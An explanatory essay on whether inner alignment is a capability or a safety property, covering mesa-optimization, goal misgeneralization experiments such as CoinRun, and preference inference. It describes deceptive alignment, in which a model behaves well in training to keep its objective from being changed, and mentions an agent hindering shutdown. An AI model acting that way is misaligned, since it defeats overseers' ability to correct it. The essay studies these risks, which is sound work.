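# Is inner alignment a capability or a safety property? How goal-directedness is told apart from competence

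## The question and the terms it uses

Inner alignment is the match between the objective that developers use to train an AI system and the objective that the trained system pursues. The two can differ because training adjusts a system according to its score, and quite different objectives can earn the same score. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) named the problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and illustrated it with a maze.

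An agent learns to find its way through mazes by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens behaviour that earns reward. It gets one point for reaching a door and nothing otherwise, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. The developers then move it to mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red. The agent may reliably walk to the blue doors. It may instead walk just as reliably to the red objects, since reaching something red earned as many points in training as reaching a door. Or it may wander and reach neither, in which case it has lost the skill of finding its way through mazes.

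The *training objective* is the loss or reward that training optimizes, here the point the agent gets for reaching a door. The *learned objective* is what the trained agent's behaviour is organized to bring about, which may be reaching doors or reaching red things. *Outer alignment* is the match between the training objective and what the designers intend. It would fail here if they wanted the agent to leave the building and half the doors opened onto cupboards. *Inner alignment* is the match between the learned objective and the training objective. It fails in the agent that heads for red objects.

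That agent is still good at mazes, but it uses its skill to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Later work calls this failure goal misgeneralization. One could still say that the agent lacks an understanding of what the reward was for. The dispute about inner alignment is over whether failures like this one come from a missing ability or from the bad use of an ability the agent has.

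### The framework of 2019

Hubinger and colleagues define the problem more narrowly than the maze example suggests. They use the word *optimizer* only for a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies and picks those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because only its designer ran a search.

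Training is also a search, through the possible settings of a network's parameters, so the training algorithm counts as an optimizer. The paper calls it the *base optimizer* and its criterion the *base objective*, which is the training objective under another name. The network that comes out of training may itself run a search. It is then a *mesa-optimizer* (the authors take "mesa" as Greek for "below", the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion in its own search is the *mesa-objective*. On the simplifying assumption that the mesa-optimizer acts optimally for its own objective, two lines give the relation:

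θ* = arg max over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = arg max over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

In the upper line, training chooses the parameters θ that do best on the base objective, based only on the policy π_θ, that is, on what the network does. In the lower line, the network picks that policy to maximize the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective does not appear in the upper line, and no programmer writes it down. Training can favour or reject it only through the behaviour it leads to. Suppose that pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else lights it, and that the reward is for light. A system that maximizes button presses will then behave exactly like one that maximizes light, so selection by output has no basis for preferring either.

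The paper also uses evolution as an example, but only as an analogy. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but it produced brains that lead people to pursue food, resources and community, and sometimes to decide against having children.

The most worrying case in the paper is *deceptive alignment*, in which a mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective learns what the base objective is and expects training to change its own objective if it scores badly. It therefore scores well to protect that objective. In the paper's toy example, an agent is trained to reach corner A of a grid but has the objective of reaching corner B. There are two training episodes and three later ones. If the agent heads for B at once, it gets there only once, because training then rewrites its objective. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its objective and reaches B in all three later ones.

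Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the machine learning systems of the day did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and that nobody knew whether future ones would. They also conceded that it would be hard to tell whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer, because the field has no precise definition of an optimizer and little insight into what networks compute. Perhaps for that reason, the term "inner alignment" has since broadened. A syllabus page, MIT's *Week 3*, introduces it as the question of whether the goals a model actually pursues match the objective of its training, which does not require the model to perform an internal search. Goals in this broader sense are called a "learned objective", and a mesa-objective is the special case in which there is a search.

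### Being able to and tending to

The title question contrasts a capability with a safety property. The field's closest formal version of this contrast is the distinction between capability and propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. A propensity matters when the system is capable of several courses of action.

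Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, make the difference exact. They start from item response theory, the statistics behind many standardized tests, in which the probability that a test-taker succeeds on an item is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the item, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they replace the single difficulty b with a band that runs from a lower limit b_l to an upper limit b_u, and they multiply two such curves:

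P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

The factor A scales the peak to 1. The probability of success is high inside the band and falls on both sides of it. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50% and $500 with a probability of 1%. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a timid system errs by taking the first option and a reckless one by taking the last. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve drops out and the formula reduces to the one for capabilities, so a capability, on this account, is a trait that a system cannot have too much of.

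*Competence* is how well a system achieves whatever it is pursuing, whether or not anyone wants the result. The red-seeking agent is highly competent. Since it can cross a maze to a target, it presumably also has the capability to reach blue doors, and would do so if someone got it to try. *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system's behaviour is organized toward a goal. Some measures of it include the ability to reach the goal and others divide that ability out, which may partly explain why people disagree about whether to class it as a capability or a safety property.

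Regulators use the same vocabulary. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names both capabilities and propensities as sources of systemic risk. In the law firm BCLP's summary, the ability to evade human oversight is a capability, and misalignment with human intent is a propensity. This classification may not settle the title question, because the same list of propensities includes a lack of performance reliability, which most engineers would call a lack of skill.

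### One trait under two headings

Surveys of AI agents tend to treat the pursuit of goals as an ability. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) sorts the criteria for being an agent into five dimensions and defines goal-directed behaviour as an agent's ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. It aims to treat all of "agenticness" as a set of measurable capabilities. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) goes further by counting the weakness of "goal-directed autonomy" in current systems as a gap for researchers to close. It defines the term as the ability to formulate objectives, plan, and sustain the pursuit over time. Its overview table of AI paradigms lists goal misalignment as a limitation of agentic AI, in the same cell as limited long-term memory.

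Neither definition has anything in it about whose objective the system pursues. The red-seeking agent would do well on both.

The alignment literature treats the same trait as a source of danger. Hubinger and colleagues see a safety problem if training unintentionally produces a powerful optimizer, whether or not its objective is the right one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats goal-directedness as central to agency, and warns that a system with a misaligned objective may look competent and helpful because helpful behaviour serves that objective.

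*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which is sceptical of the step from misalignment to catastrophe, finds that the usual definitions of "misaligned" have in common only goals or behaviours that people did not intend or do not want. A system that valued humans drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned. A failure of inner alignment can therefore be trivial, and showing that a wrong learned objective is dangerous takes further argument.

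*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018), which predates the term inner alignment, defines alignment without reference to ability. It calls an AI aligned with an operator H when the AI "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition concerns motives and explicitly excludes knowledge and skill. If an assistant buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges, the assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned. Teaching it more about H would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. Christiano later used the more specific name *intent alignment*, for instance in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021).

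Intent alignment is a relation between a system's motives and a person, while inner alignment is a relation between a learned objective and the training objective. A system that has perfectly absorbed a badly chosen reward is inner aligned but not intent aligned. Neither relation measures how well the system performs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) objects that if people take every harmful outcome as evidence of misalignment, the word becomes a catch-all for failure that nobody can test on its own. Christiano's definition of intent alignment at least avoids this problem, because it allows that a bad outcome may come from a well-meant error.

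Christiano names two problems with the definition. It is imprecise, because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and we cannot simply infer a system's motives from its training objective. It also stops making sense at very low levels of ability. If an assistant cannot recognize H or communicate with H, there may be no fact about whether it is aligned with H. I think a related problem can arise at any level of ability. A system may be so wrong about what H wants that "trying to help and mistaken" and "pursuing something else" describe its behaviour equally well. Motive and ability can therefore be hard to tell apart in a given case, even though the definition separates them.

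### Three questions in one

People who ask whether inner alignment is a capability or a safety property may have any of these in mind:

(a) Is pursuing objectives at all an ability?

(b) Does having the right objective come with greater ability?

(c) Should work on inner alignment count as capability research or as safety research?

The answers can differ. Someone can consistently believe that pursuing objectives is an ability, that a more able system is no more likely to have the right objective, and that companies will do much of the work of correcting wrong objectives anyway because customers dislike products that pursue them.

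On whether pursuing objectives is an ability, Hubinger and colleagues have an argument for yes. Suppose that a system will meet N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and that training has a total of P bits of optimization to spend. Getting a network that can do x bits of search by itself costs f(x). Training spreads the remainder over all the situations as ready-made habits, while the network can direct its own search at whichever situation it is in. The optimization available in each situation is therefore

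(P − f(x))/N + x

When N is small, as in tic-tac-toe, ready-made habits are enough. As N grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and performance comes to depend on the network's own search. The paper describes this as a toy model with questionable assumptions. If it is roughly right, though, training for good performance in a varied world favours systems that pursue objectives, for the same reason that it favours any other useful skill. Under the definitions of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, however, a trait that a system can have too much of is a propensity. Pursuing objectives fits that description, because a system can pursue an objective further than anyone wanted.

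None of this bears on which objective the system has. With better eyesight and faster planning, the red-seeking agent would reach the red objects sooner. In the 2019 paper's examples, greater capability can bring a system's behavior closer to the base objective or move it further away. A small network may be unable to represent the base objective faithfully, and a larger one could then come closer to it. But the paper also describes a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well because it wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed, and it would stop cleaning if it understood the world better. The paper's guess was that systems would first become competent at pursuing proxies, which are stand-ins that usually correlate with the base objective, and would then "possibly" become more robustly aligned.

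How people classify the research depends a good deal on what they mean by "alignment". *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) identifies three meanings. Under Task Reliability, a system is misaligned wherever its output falls short of the most competent output, so alignment is a capability by definition. Social Judiciousness is about whether deployed systems create or worsen bad trends in society. Takeover Avoidance is about systems that optimize for undesirable effects in the world, and it includes inner alignment as Hubinger and colleagues conceived it. These systems do harm through misdirected competence, whereas biased or unreliable systems often do harm through incompetence.

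The same work can therefore be progress to one person and a setback to another. Getting language models to make things up less often makes them more reliable, but someone worried about takeover would also see it as making a possibly misaligned system more competent. Jha and colleagues expect such a person to object unless the work comes with specific countermeasures.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) distinguishes alignment research from mainstream AI research by the evidence each requires. Mainstream research demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment research has to demonstrate what nobody can make it do, so the 0.1% of cases where a system fails are more informative than its score of 99.9%. In *AI alignment topics*, a note on what he hoped to fund, Christiano used a comparative test instead, saying he wanted work that "advances AI alignment more than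 it advances AI in general".

These tests can give different results in the maze example. Adding blue doors to the training mazes corrects the learned objective, at least for colour, but any developer who wanted a better maze robot would do the same, so it would probably fail Christiano's test. A method for reading the learned objective off the network's internals would pass easily, since it doesn't help the agent solve mazes. A developer who added the blue doors and then searched hard for some other arrangement of shapes and colours that still sent the agent to the wrong object would be producing the evidence that *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* requires, using the same agent and mazes.

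## Losing a skill versus keeping it and pursuing something else

In the mazes with blue doors, the agent that walks to red objects and the agent that wanders about both score zero, so the score alone doesn't distinguish them. Machine learning researchers usually measure robustness in this way, with a single number for how much worse a system performs in new situations than in training. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposed two quantities instead, labelled roughly "capabilities" and "alignment". The first is whether a system's skills carry over to a new situation, and the second is whether what it pursues there still matches the training objective. Mikulik developed the idea with Hubinger and others while they were working on the 2019 paper, but it didn't fit naturally into that paper.

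The textbook chapter *Goal Misgeneralization*, from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, illustrates the four combinations with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player has to get past monsters and lava to reach a coin. In training the coin always sits at the far right of the level. Suppose that somebody then moves it:

| | The agent goes for the coin | The agent does not go for the coin |
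|---|---|---|
| **Its skills carry over** | It dodges the obstacles and collects the coin | It dodges the obstacles and runs past the coin |
| **Its skills do not carry over** | It heads for the coin and dies in the lava | It blunders into obstacles and ignores the coin |

The agent that dodges everything and runs past the coin is the example of goal misgeneralization. The chapter treats the two incompetent agents as little cause for concern because they can't do much damage. That is true in a video game but less so for a car. Mikulik made the more careful claim that competent pursuit of the wrong objective "seems in general more dangerous", since a sufficiently capable agent might, for example, hinder people who try to shut it down. More robustness is therefore not always better, because the owners of a system with the wrong objective may prefer it to get totally confused in a new situation.

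Mikulik admitted that there was no obvious way to measure the two axes. A commenter suggested measuring the first by using the system's behaviour in the new situation to infer what reward it seems to be pursuing, training a second system until it does equally well on that reward, and counting the training steps. A high count would mean that the first system was still skilled at something. This only works if the inferred reward is the right one, and inferring the right reward is the hard part.

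### Hubinger's definitions

In 2020 Hubinger turned the two axes into a set of definitions. They rest on the *behavioural objective*, which is the objective that a system appears to be optimizing, judging by what it does. A system has capability robustness if it also does well on its behavioural objective in new situations. It has objective robustness (another name for goal robustness) if perfect pursuit of its behavioural objective would be acceptable by the standard of the training objective. The terms fit together like this:

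alignment ⇐ intent alignment + capability robustness

intent alignment ⇐ outer alignment + objective robustness

objective robustness ⇐ inner alignment (in systems that run an internal search)

On each line, achieving what is on the right is enough to achieve what is on the left. A system has "alignment" in the top line only if it does nothing that people would judge bad or dangerous, so a system with good intentions can still fail through incompetence. Hubinger's "intent alignment" is close to Christiano's, but Hubinger defines it by what a system's behaviour appears to aim at, while Christiano defines it by the system's motives.

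Capability robustness and objective robustness are therefore on different branches. When asked whether inner alignment was just robustness under another name, Hubinger answered that it is only one type of robustness problem, since systems can also fail in new situations by losing competence. Under these definitions, inner alignment belongs with intent rather than capability. Only evidence from trained systems can show whether real failures divide so neatly.

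### The coin, the cheese and the keys

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced the failure in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and to their knowledge were the first to do so. In the 2022 version of the paper, they renamed the failure "goal misgeneralization", a term Rohin Shah had proposed.

For CoinRun, they trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. An agent can't memorize routes through that many levels, so it has to learn to deal with obstacles in general. They then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and carried on competently to the end of the level.

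These accidents are common enough to make the score alone misleading. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) ran the same test with an invisible coin, and their agent earned almost the same reward as when it could see the coin.

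Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels, then tested all of them with the coin always in a random place. They counted an agent that died or got stuck as a failure of capability, and one that missed the coin and reached the end of the level as a failure of its objective. Agents ran past the coin less often when more of the training levels had random coins. One reader of their plot noticed that 2% was already enough to cut this failure to about a third, but that failures of capability became more frequent. The reader guessed that these agents had learned that they should do something harder than run right but weren't yet good enough to do it.

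The CoinRun agent has two parts. The *actor* picks the moves, while the *critic* estimates how much reward to expect from the current position, and training uses that estimate to improve the actor. Koch and colleagues looked at the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The team then built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. An actor seeking the positions the critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but the agent kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. So the actor had learned something like "move right", the critic had learned something like "get to the wall", and neither had learned "get the coin". Even in an agent this simple, the learned objective differs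 depending on which part one examines. Only the actor's objective shows in the agent's behaviour, since the critic doesn't choose moves.

In a maze game, an agent was trained to reach a piece of cheese that always lay in the upper right corner. When the cheese was moved, the agent still went to that corner. In another version, the agent was trained to reach a yellow gem in a random place, then tested on a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It occasionally got stuck in a corner but otherwise almost always went for the star. It's hard to call this a mistake, because the training didn't establish whether the goal was yellow objects or gems.

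The third game contains keys and chests. Opening a chest earns reward and uses up a key, while picking up a key earns nothing. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so looking for keys was always useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Collecting surplus keys looks like a wrong goal, while trying to reach the displayed keys looks more like a lack of skill, since the agent evidently couldn't tell the inventory from the maze. But only an agent that pursues keys would make that mistake.

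Koch and colleagues give three prerequisites for such failures. Training has to be varied enough to produce robust skills, some proxy has to track the reward during training, and that proxy has to stop tracking the reward later. They think almost any realistic task will meet the first two conditions. The outcome then depends mostly on the system's *inductive biases*, meaning the tendency of a network and its training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others. An agent is more likely to adopt a proxy that is simpler than the real reward or that it encounters more often, as with keys and chests.

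One can still describe the CoinRun result as a missing skill, since the agent never learned the general capability of pursuing a coin. The team considered this description but found it less natural than saying the agent had a wrong objective. One reason to agree is that knowing the agent goes to the end of the level lets us predict what it will do in levels nobody has tried, while knowing it can't pursue coins only lets us predict what it won't do.

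### A bad guide and a needless question

Video games with one moved object don't show whether the same failure occurs in systems built for other purposes. Shah and colleagues found a case in an agent that another team had trained to learn from demonstrations. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one, and it can see the rewards it has received. In training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the correct order alongside the agent, and the agent learned to follow the bot.

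Shah and colleagues changed the test situation in two ways. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around all the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. The same agent can lose its skills or misuse them, depending on what has changed. An agent that acts at random or does nothing usually scores 0 or 1 in this game, while the agent that followed the anti-expert ended far below zero. This gives some support to Mikulik's view that keeping the skill can be worse than losing it, at least when someone has set up a bad example to follow.

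Their second case involves no reinforcement learning. The researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates simple sums such as j + o − 6. Each example had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked the user for both values before answering. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. When it got 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer 8 only after the user told it. The prompt had explicitly asked for the sum's value once all variables were known.

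Gopher could clearly add 6 and 2. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering, which fits all ten examples as well as the intended goal does. Gopher might instead have failed to understand the instruction. They try to exclude such cases by defining goal misgeneralization to require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning roughly that a little tuning would get it to do the task well.

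A third example shows how becoming better at a task can bring out a wrong goal. An agent in a grid world earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster the more of them were left. It learned continually, with no separate test phase. At first it was so bad at chopping that getting faster always increased its reward, and "chop as fast as possible" earned as much as "chop sustainably". Once it became good at chopping, though nothing else had changed, it cut down every tree in most of its environments and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned restraint.

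Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to display the failure, so the examples give little information about how common it is. They are also unsure about one example, InstructGPT. OpenAI trained this model to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative even when the answer does harm. But the people who rated its answers in training were told to put helpfulness first, so they may well have preferred such answers, in which case the feedback was at fault.

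### Correcting the goal in training

More varied training can help. When Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, their agent learned to get coins anywhere in the level. But developers have to know in advance which feature to vary. A scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic might keep booking restaurants during it, and few developers would have thought to include a pandemic in the training.

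*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies a method that searches for the useful situations automatically. An adversary picks levels where the agent has high *regret*, which is the best possible score on a level minus the agent's score, and the agent trains on those levels. In CoinRun, an agent that always runs right has high regret on a level with the coin in the middle, because a coin collector would score much better there, so the adversary will pick such levels. The paper reports that this kind of training helps against goal misgeneralization. An adversary that instead picked the levels with the lowest expected score might settle on levels where no agent could score well, and these don't distinguish a coin collector from an agent that runs right. Even with regret, the adversary can only choose among levels that the designers have made possible, so the method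 is still limited by what they can imagine.

In the 2023 CoinRun replication, the ACE agent kept learning in levels where the coin had been moved, but without reward information from those levels. The paper reports that the agent generalized to the correct goal.

In language models, adding the right data seems to help less. *Selective Generalization*, a study posted on the Alignment Forum, examines training that improves a model's capabilities but also changes its behaviour in unwanted ways. In an extreme case from earlier work, a model fine-tuned only on insecure code gave wildly misaligned answers on other subjects. Mixing examples of aligned behaviour into the training data was not enough to prevent the unwanted changes. A simple penalty worked better than more sophisticated methods. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another,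 to keep the model's outputs on the alignment examples from drifting. The study found a consistent tradeoff between capabilities and alignment across methods. One would expect this if the two are separate quantities, but also if the methods are just crude.

Some remedies improve both an agent's skill and its choice of goals. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with agents that propose targets to themselves and then estimate whether they can reach them. These agents can overestimate their chances. More accurate estimates improve an agent's skill, since judging whether a target is reachable requires knowing how to get there. They also make the agent less likely to favour a bad target. The paper accepts the distinction between goals and capabilities as a sensible way to describe behaviour, but inside this agent one component affects both.

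### Cases that are hard to sort

In the comments on *2-D Robustness*, a reader asked for an example of a capability failure that isn't also a failure of the objective. One commenter offered the well-known picture of a panda altered by a small, carefully computed disturbance. People still see a panda, but an image classifier gives the wrong label. The commenter argued that a classifier has no internal search and hence no objective of its own, so only its capability can have failed. The reader then asked why the error isn't a failure to pursue the objective, if the objective is to classify pandas accurately.

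Koch and colleagues side with the first commenter and count doctored images as failures of capability. But Shah and colleagues describe some other classifiers as having goals. One system for detecting skin cancer was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph, and they suggest its goal can be interpreted as detecting rulers. The difference may be whether the system does some simple task well. Detecting rulers is such a task, and knowing that the system does it lets us predict its answer to a new photograph. There is no comparable description for the panda, unless the disturbance contains a pattern that really did help to predict labels in training. Another commenter pointed out that classifiers do rely on such fragile patterns because they improve the score. To the extent that this explains the panda, the doctored picture resembles the photograph with the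 ruler.

A cleaner example of a pure skill failure, which the same commenter proposed, is a robot that plans by searching for movements that score well on a reward function its engineers wrote by hand. In a new environment, the search may be too weak to find a good plan, so the robot scores badly on the reward function in its own code. This happens in practice because many motion planners only improve a plan by small local steps and get stuck if they start from a poor one. If the robot did well once it had a stronger search, with the reward function unchanged, there would be little reason to blame the objective.

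But one can redescribe even this failure as the competent pursuit of a different goal. Someone who watches the robot and assumes that it plans perfectly will infer a reward function that makes its clumsy movements optimal and differs from the one in the code. One can assign an objective to anything this way. Hubinger and colleagues had already noted in 2019 that even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective of sorts, which is to behave like a bottle cap.

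Hubinger's 2020 definitions have serious trouble separating failures of capability from failures of objective. If the behavioural objective is whatever makes the system's behaviour optimal, no system can do badly on it, so nothing counts as a failure of capability. If we judge capability by the training objective instead, every failure of capability is also a failure of objective, since an incompetent system doesn't behave as if it were optimizing the training objective. One might allow for errors when inferring the behavioural objective, but then one has to decide what counts as an error and what counts as an odd preference.

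The usual reply is that people have more evidence than a record of behaviour. The commenter who proposed the robot conceded that, by a theorem of Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, behaviour can't be separated into planning and preference without further assumptions. He added that such assumptions are available all the time. People can often tell whether somebody is failing through incompetence or because they want something else, and researchers can change a model's prompt or fine-tune it and see what happens. Koch and colleagues apply a stricter rule in their own experiments, attributing an objective to an agent only if describing the agent as pursuing it helps predict what the agent does, which excludes an objective that merely lists the agent's actions.

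These replies work for the clear cases. We can tell without a theory of preferences that the CoinRun agent is good at running right, or that an agent stuck near the top of its map can no longer find its way. The CoinRun researchers concluded in a companion discussion that failures lie on a spectrum between lost skill and wrong objective, with no sharp boundary. Goals can be intermediate too. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent trained on short episodes full of monsters kept collecting protective shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples, which were the only source of reward. It still collected some apples, so its goal lay somewhere between the intended one and collecting only shields.

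### What "inner" should cover

Hubinger reserves "inner alignment" for systems that carry out an internal search, and uses "objective robustness" for the rest. The argument for this narrow sense is that such a system contains its objective as the criterion for its search, so whether the objective is right is a fact about the network and not about how someone describes its behaviour. Deceptive alignment also seems to need something like internal search, since it involves planning to protect an objective from training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still distinguishes goal misgeneralization, which it treats as learning a correct goal in the wrong domain, from mesa-optimization, which it says may by its nature conceal itself.

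Shah and colleagues use the broad sense. Their definition requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor a "desire" to pursue it. They equate inner misalignment with any gap between the objective used to build a system and the one its behaviour reveals, and treat mesa-optimization as one type of goal misgeneralization. One argument for the broad sense is that the CoinRun agent plainly does something competent that nobody wanted, even though nobody knows whether it searches internally. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise uses "goal misgeneralization" for a learned goal that looks right in training but proves wrong later, even when the reward is perfectly specified.

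In the 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues argue that mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization are distinct, and that neither is a subset of the other. They reason that a mesa-optimizer may have the right objective, and that a system that does no search can still misgeneralize. A mesa-optimizer may also cause trouble in situations just like those in training, for instance by deceiving people, so its failures need not involve generalization.

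The answer to the title question depends on whether inner misalignment is defined narrowly or broadly. Under the narrow definition, only a system capable of internal search can be inner misaligned, while under the broad one a skin-cancer classifier can be too. Some participants in the debate are tired of the term because everyone uses it differently. Others reply that people mostly agree on the examples, which seems enough for experiments, if not for a theory.

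Alex Turner argues that splitting alignment into outer and inner turns one hard problem into two even harder ones. According to a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023), he is criticizing a three-step strategy: express very precisely what we want as a loss function, train on it, and get the AI to care exclusively about optimizing it. He holds that each step adds an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. The textbook chapter *Goal Misgeneralization* supports him on the last step. Reward makes some behaviours more likely in future, much as breeding only the dogs that sit on command would eventually produce dogs that sit. These dogs would never have received a biscuit, so there is no reason to expect them to care about biscuits.

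Turner's argument counts against this strategy, but people can distinguish outer from inner alignment without adopting it. In Hubinger's scheme, outer and inner alignment are together sufficient for intent alignment, but he states that a system can be aligned without being inner aligned. Rohin Shah prefers to divide the problem into getting good behaviour in training situations and then making sure the system never does anything catastrophic in other situations. Neither task requires a perfect loss function or a system whose goal is to minimise it.

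Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects to the word "misgeneralization". He compares two AIs that both appear to make people happy during training. One cares about happiness, but its concept of happiness differs from ours in extreme cases, and once it is powerful enough it locks everyone in a cell and pumps them full of opiates. The other never pursued happiness, but had a mixture of other goals that happened to produce pleasant behaviour and stop doing so when it gains more power. Soares finds the word misleading for both, and more so for the second. For example, when primates became clever enough to invent condoms, they weren't misgeneralizing a concept of genetic fitness, because they had never had one.

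One reply uses Shah and colleagues' definition, which only compares behaviour in two settings and involves no claim about concepts. By this definition, the trained system as a whole generalizes badly. But the same word then covers both of Soares's AIs, although they would need different repairs. The first needs a better concept of happiness, and the second needs to be made to care about happiness at all. The CoinRun agent is probably closer to the second, because neither its choice of moves nor its estimates of value depended on the coin.

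Soares's main worry is that lumping the two together makes both easy to dismiss as a "skill issue" that will go away once AI systems understand people better. He accepts that they will, and says GPT-4 could already explain why drugging isolated people doesn't count as making them happy. But if developers rewarded a system for making people happy and separately taught it what people mean by "happy", the goal it acquired from the rewards might still differ wildly from the meaning it learned.

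## Why behaviour alone does not show what a system wants

Calling the CoinRun agent skilled but wrongly aimed splits its behaviour into a skill and an aim, but nobody observes either of them separately. The same difficulty arises with people. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers what reward a person is pursuing from how they act. The method usually assumes that people choose well apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what the program can infer without information about how rational the person is.

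They describe an agent as a pair. A *reward function* R gives a value to each action in each situation. A *planner* p turns the reward function into a policy π, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. All of the agent's skill and all of its biases belong to the planner. A pair fits the behaviour if

p(R) = π

The program's only input is the policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the best case, in which the program is given π in full. It can then already predict every action, so further observation would add no information.

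Suppose that an agent always takes tea when someone offers it tea or coffee. At least three pairs fit:

| The agent is | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A competent tea-lover | 1 | −1 | Takes the option with the higher reward |
| A coffee-lover that reliably defeats itself | −1 | 1 | Takes the option with the lower reward |
| A creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards are |

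These agents behave identically as long as the planner stays the same, but helping them get what they want would mean treating them differently. A good waiter would bring tea to the tea-lover and coffee to the coffee-lover, and needn't worry about the creature of habit. Training that repaired the coffee-lover's planner would make that agent switch drinks.

Any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. A machine that acts on its guess about the reward therefore risks a large loss. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits the observed behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

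### Why simplicity does not help

Nobody would seriously propose the self-defeating coffee-lover, and one natural reason is that it seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how complicated something is by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it.

Take any pair that fits the behaviour, including the true one. A short program can run its planner on its reward function and output the policy, so describing the policy takes at most a few more bits than describing the pair. Another short program can turn the policy into a creature of habit, by combining the instruction "follow this policy" with a reward of zero. The creature of habit is therefore almost as simple as the simplest explanation there is:

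K(creature of habit) ≤ K(p, R) + c, for every pair (p, R) that fits

Here K is the complexity and c is a small constant. The same holds for an agent that gets a point for doing whatever the policy prescribes. Under that account, people never make mistakes, so someone who misses a train wanted to miss it.

The last step is to take the true pair of planner and reward function, negate the reward function, and change the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The two changes cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same and the description hardly grows. Simplicity therefore can't reliably distinguish what somebody wants from its exact opposite. A preference for short programs might favour one pair by a few bits, but later observations couldn't add to that lead because both pairs make the same predictions.

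The proof needs a programming language in which these small operations are short to write. One could invent a language in which the true pair is the single symbol 0, but that would build the answer into the language. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't favour the true pair either, because the creature of habit runs about as fast as the policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair for a human being is much more complex than the simplest one, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The true pair must correctly describe such details as biases, while the creature of habit has no biases.

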